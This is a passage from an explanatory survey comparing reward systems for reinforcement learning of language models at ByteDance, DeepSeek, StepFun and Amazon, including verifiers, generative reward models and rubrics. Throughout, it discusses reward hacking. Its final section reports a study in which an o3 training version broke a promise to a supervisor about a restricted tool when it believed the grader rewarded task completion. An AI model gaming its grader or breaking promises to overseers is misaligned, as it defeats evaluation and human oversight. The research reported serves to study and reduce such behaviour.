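Difficult examples can harm preference training. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on half of the pairs and measured the models' loss on the other half, treating high loss as a sign of difficulty. Training on only the easier half of a large dataset raised one 7-billion-parameter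 model's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1%. Mislabelled pairs did not seem to be the main cause, since reversing the labels on the hardest 40% did not help.

This does not directly contradict Pre-PPO. Gao, Li and colleagues measured how hard it was to learn a preference between two fixed answers, while Pre-PPO measures how well the policy's own answers score. In PPO, the policy also generates new answers as it improves. Gao, Li and colleagues tested their principle only for DPO and say that this limits its direct application to RLHF.

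Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They ranked prompts by the average reward of ten sampled answers and also trained with DPO, using a reward model to choose the best and worst of several answers for each training pair. Keeping only the highest-scoring 30% of prompts, the opposite of what Pre-PPO would recommend, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 34.4% to 38.9%.

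The timing of the scores may explain part of the conflict. Xiao and colleagues scored answers from the starting model, so a high score probably meant an easy prompt. Pre-PPO scores answers after a PPO run has already taught the policy to hack, so high scores are less trustworthy. Model strength also matters. For a stronger model of the same size, hard and easier prompts gave almost equal win rates, 34.3% and 34.8%, and ByteDance's models were much larger.

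Reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives results closer to ByteDance's. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt instead of training a value model. Training on the hardest 10% of school mathematics problems improved a 14-billion-parameter model by 39.4 points, compared with 8.3 points for the easiest 10%. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, and the hard problems kept producing a mixture for longer.

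This benefit has a limit. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, also trained a model on school mathematics with GRPO, updating their difficulty estimates as it learned. Moving from medium to moderately harder problems raised accuracy from 64.5% to 65.9%, but even harder problems lowered it to 64.1%. The conflicting results also depend on how researchers define difficulty, though Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, note contradictory findings even among studies that measure it by the reward gap between the better and worse answer.

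Difficulty rankings carry over only partly between models. Xiao and colleagues found that more than 9,000 of the roughly 15,000 prompts in one model's hardest quarter were also in another's. Gao, Li and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a 3-billion-parameter model's ranking than with its own. ByteDance's large model might therefore have gained more from prompts selected using its own scores. Even for the small model, the scores describe a policy from the end of the first run, while the policy trained in the second run has weaknesses that change as it learns.

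## How does it compare with the reward systems of other developers?

The Chinese company DeepSeek separated checked rewards from judged ones in two models before ByteDance did. Shen and colleagues credit DeepSeek-V3 as a precedent for their GenRM and DeepSeek-R1 as a precedent for their verifiers.

### The DeepSeek models

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that reinforcement learning works very well where outside tools can easily check an answer, but that hard-coding such feedback is impractical for more general tasks. For open-ended questions, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 itself judge the answers and combined several of its votes. Taking the majority of six votes raised the model's RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6.

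DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), because it had seen such models hacked in large-scale training and retraining them takes a lot of compute. Instead, rules compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, and code has to pass a set of test cases. ByteDance's system is less strict, since it lets a GenRM score mathematics if the GenRM is given the correct answer.

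For general questions, DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 had compared each pair four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the winning and losing answers similar in length across the dataset, so the reward model was less likely to learn to favor long answers.

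According to a later revision of the R1 report, the final round of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team applied preference rewards from these models only in the last 400 because they found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking. Shen and colleagues took the same precaution when they decided to start with code, though they may not have known about this finding.

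Most of the hybrid reward therefore came from earlier work. Shen and colleagues added a comparison of how long each scorer resists hacking, and a method of choosing and ordering prompts based on that comparison. They describe their contribution similarly, as a method for constructing training data under a reward system that is already robust.

### Later models at ByteDance

ByteDance applied a version of the idea to a larger project, a reasoning model with 200 billion parameters. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes the model, is dated a week after the last revision of Shen and colleagues' preprint. The model's open-ended prompts came from the training data of an earlier model, Doubao 1.5 Pro. The team dropped any prompt whose reward had risen by more than a set amount during Doubao's training, and cited Shen and colleagues for this step.

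Unlike Pre-PPO, this filter uses the rise in reward instead of the final score, and the reasoning behind it is different. The Seed1.5-Thinking team suspected that these prompts were too simple or already overrepresented, and found in separate experiments that over-optimizing them made the model stop exploring too early. This argument concerns shrinking variety, the second of Shen and colleagues' two bottlenecks, and would hold even if none of the high scores came from hacking.

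A pairwise GenRM still scores open-ended answers. The team found that this made mixed training more stable, possibly because the GenRM gives fewer extreme scores. A verifier's reward is typically 0 or 1, but a Bradley-Terry score has no fixed range, so one story with an unusually high score of 8 could outweigh several correct proofs in the same batch.

For mathematics, ByteDance switched to a language model called Seed-Verifier, which checks whether a solution's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer. The earlier scorer judged whether the solution was better than a correct reference, and in ByteDance's first run, solutions appeared to beat correct references. Seed-Verifier avoids this problem. A second version, Seed-Thinking-Verifier, reasons before it decides, which helps with cases such as 2¹⁹ and 524,288, a match that the simpler verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

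On 456 hand-labelled cases, the reasoning verifier was right 99.3% of the time and the simpler one 82.7%. The team picked those cases because the simpler verifier could not handle them reliably, so the gap overstates the usual difference. On training examples, both were more than 98% accurate. The team also says detailed reasoning makes the verifier harder to hack. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, however, the fine-tuned verifier that wrote out its reasoning was the one the policy fooled.

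For some prompts, Seed1.5-Thinking scores responses with both a verifier and a reward model, which Shen and colleagues' system never does. Using both would suit a prompt for an essay with a strict word limit, because a program can count the words but cannot judge the prose.

ByteDance Seed's later model cards, *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) and *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), focus on benchmark results and example tasks rather than training methods, so they provide little evidence about whether the company still uses the 2025 reward system.

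### Two systems from 2026

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes the most similar reward system outside ByteDance. Rule-based programs check code, logic and instruction-following, while language models verify answers in mathematics and science. In a test on an internal model, these model-based verifiers beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by an average of 2.0%. For open-ended tasks, a GenRM compares each answer with a fixed reference, as in ByteDance's system.

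StepFun's GenRM generates reasoning before giving a score. It can pick the better answer for a bad reason, and ordinary training would still reward it. StepFun therefore added a second model, MetaRM, which checks GenRM's reasoning during training and lowers its reward when the logic is flawed. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, GenRM with MetaRM outperformed GenRM alone by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. This suggests that MetaRM makes GenRM a better judge, but not necessarily one that is more resistant to reward hacking.

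StepFun also penalizes some known tricks directly. The GenRM lowers its score for excessive length, and answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get no reward. Such rules are clear and easy to apply, but they cover only tricks the developer has already noticed.

ByteDance trains one policy on all skills, so it needs a training order that brings them to their peaks at about the same time. StepFun instead trains separate experts in different domains and then trains a single model on their answers, so in principle it can stop each expert's training at its peak.

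*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that is closer to ByteDance's in the order of its training. The team trained an open model with 106 billion parameters in eight consecutive stages: supervised fine-tuning, reasoning, coding, instruction-following, three kinds of agent work and finally RLHF with a learned reward model. They put RLHF last because the learned reward was the easiest to hack, and starting late gave the policy less time to exploit it.

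One stage, instruction-following, departs from the pattern of hard checks first, because it uses an AI judge but comes before two agent stages with stricter rewards. Chang and colleagues reasoned that the policy already followed instructions fairly well and so had little room to game the judge. They saw no serious hacking at that stage. If they are right, the risk of hacking depends on how much the policy still has to change as well as on the type of scorer. This would complicate Shen and colleagues' ranking, which is based only on the scorer.

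The agreement between the two teams is encouraging, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full controlled comparisons. Their order of training stages also doesn't protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters. The coding-agent stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 65.6 to 67.8, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. ByteDance may lose less of its earlier gains, because it keeps training on code and mathematics after adding the open-ended prompts.

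Amazon's choice of RLHF prompts raises a problem for Pre-PPO. The team considered three public datasets and found that the reward model could not reliably score the varied, complex prompts in one of them, HelpSteer3. When the policy trained on those prompts, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. The team instead used HH-RLHF, with its faulty examples removed. The final stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, with little change on the other benchmarks the team monitored.

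Pre-PPO could select the kind of prompt that caused trouble here, because if the scorer cannot recognize a good answer, the score stays low however much the policy improves. The Amazon result does not test this directly, since it compares whole datasets and uses a BT model without reference answers. But in most of their earlier reinforcement learning stages, Chang and colleagues removed both the prompts that the policy always solved and those it never solved. Pre-PPO has no equivalent filter for prompts that the policy never solves.

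The training algorithm can also make unreliable scores more harmful. GRPO, which both DeepSeek and Amazon use, normally calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of 16 scores 1.0 and the rest score 0, the winner's advantage is 3.75. It would still be 3.75 if the winner had scored only 0.1, perhaps through a grading error, because the division removes the size of the gap. Chang and colleagues left out the division when training their search agent. In a paired test, the run without it did better at every matched check, scoring 55.8 to 64.8 compared with 49.7 to 58.7.

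| System | Checked rewards | Judged rewards | Measures against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Rules and test cases for mathematics, code and logic | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |
| Shen and colleagues | Sandbox tests for code | GenRM with a correct or best-of-N answer | Low-scoring new prompts; code and mathematics first |
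| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Tests for code and puzzles; model-based verifier for science and mathematics | Pairwise GenRM | Prompts with large reward gains removed; verifier that reasons |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Rules for code, logic and instructions; model-based verifiers for science and mathematics | GenRM with a fixed reference; rubrics for research reports | Check on the judge's reasoning; no reward for certain faults |
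| Chang and colleagues | Verifiers for reasoning and code; tests for coding agents | Rubrics for instructions; BT model for open-ended answers | Learned reward last; length penalty |

### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

The main alternative to a single overall verdict is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a language model applies one at a time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion a weight w, which is positive for desirable features and negative for undesirable ones. A verifier sets g to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it does not. The reward is

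R = [ Σ w·g (desirable) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (undesirable) ] / Σ |w|

For example, a rubric for a question about a child's fever might give 5 points for the right dose of medicine, 3 for listing warning signs and −2 for recommending aspirin. An answer that gives the dose, omits the warning signs and doesn't mention aspirin earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. This score can be traced to particular strengths and omissions, unlike a 0.7 from a GenRM.

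Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. A reference panel of three more capable models from different companies checked the results but never supplied the training reward. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected.

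With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both verifiers made similar kinds of errors. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were only implied, or accepted loosely related points.

The team also found another warning sign. It had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the policy was to write the same answers without it. This gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel of stronger judges.

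A better verifier did not solve the whole problem. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but its factual correctness fell by 0.85 and its conciseness by 2.91.

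The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% went to avoiding errors and other faults. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. They also relied on AI judges throughout, although they had compared the panel's use of the criteria with that of human experts.

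The result is mildly encouraging for ByteDance. Comparing a whole response with a reference answer can penalize padding or a false claim that no rubric covers, and here the overall judges detected a decline that the rubric did not capture. But those judges were strong models that the policy had never trained against. ByteDance's GenRM supplies the reward throughout training, so the policy has many chances to find flaws that it doesn't penalize.

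### The Constitutional AI suggestion

Shen and colleagues suggest improving the GenRM on open-ended tasks by training it on data in the style of Constitutional AI. In this method, from the American developer Anthropic, a model judges answers according to written principles. The data would teach the GenRM to notice small differences, such as between a request for "reviews" and one for "critical reviews". The policy could then learn these distinctions by reinforcement learning.

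They describe Constitutional AI as a response to the failure of ordinary AI feedback to capture fine distinctions. This is an unusual reading of Anthropic's 2022 paper, which is subtitled *Harmlessness from AI Feedback*. DeepSeek's use of the method is closer to the original. DeepSeek-V3 judges answers, and written principles steer the result. Rubrics extend the idea by replacing one general set of principles with separate criteria for each prompt.

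The proposal addresses the GenRM's insensitivity to small changes, but Shen and colleagues did not test it, and it is unclear whether it would reduce hacking. A judge that detects finer details also gives the policy more details to exploit. One example of refined vocabulary that Shen and colleagues give is Claude's frequent use of poetic phrases like "moonlight as in a dream". If a judge scores such a phrase highly, the phrase can become a mannerism after training rewards it thousands of times.

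### Learning to please the grader

All these systems try to make the reward match what the developer wants. Even when they succeed, good results do not show why a model behaves well. It may have learned to do the task, or to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model can behave well while its grader rewards good behavior.

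The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for it by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of the same model and trained both on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded a certain behavior and a developer that wanted the opposite, and the other set reversed the roles. The measure is

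grader gap = rate of the behavior when the grader favors it − rate when the developer favors it

A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

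The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and these were unfinished versions of one model. Still, the method seems to measure something real. When the researchers applied it to an open model deliberately trained to hack its rewards, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues did not study ByteDance's models, so their results do not show that the hybrid reward produces reward-seeking. But neither ByteDance's test scores nor its human evaluation could rule it out. More reliable scorers reduce the number of cases in which satisfying the grader earns more reward than doing the task. In all other cases, a model whose goal is to do the task and one whose goal is to satisfy the grader give the same answers and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the first.
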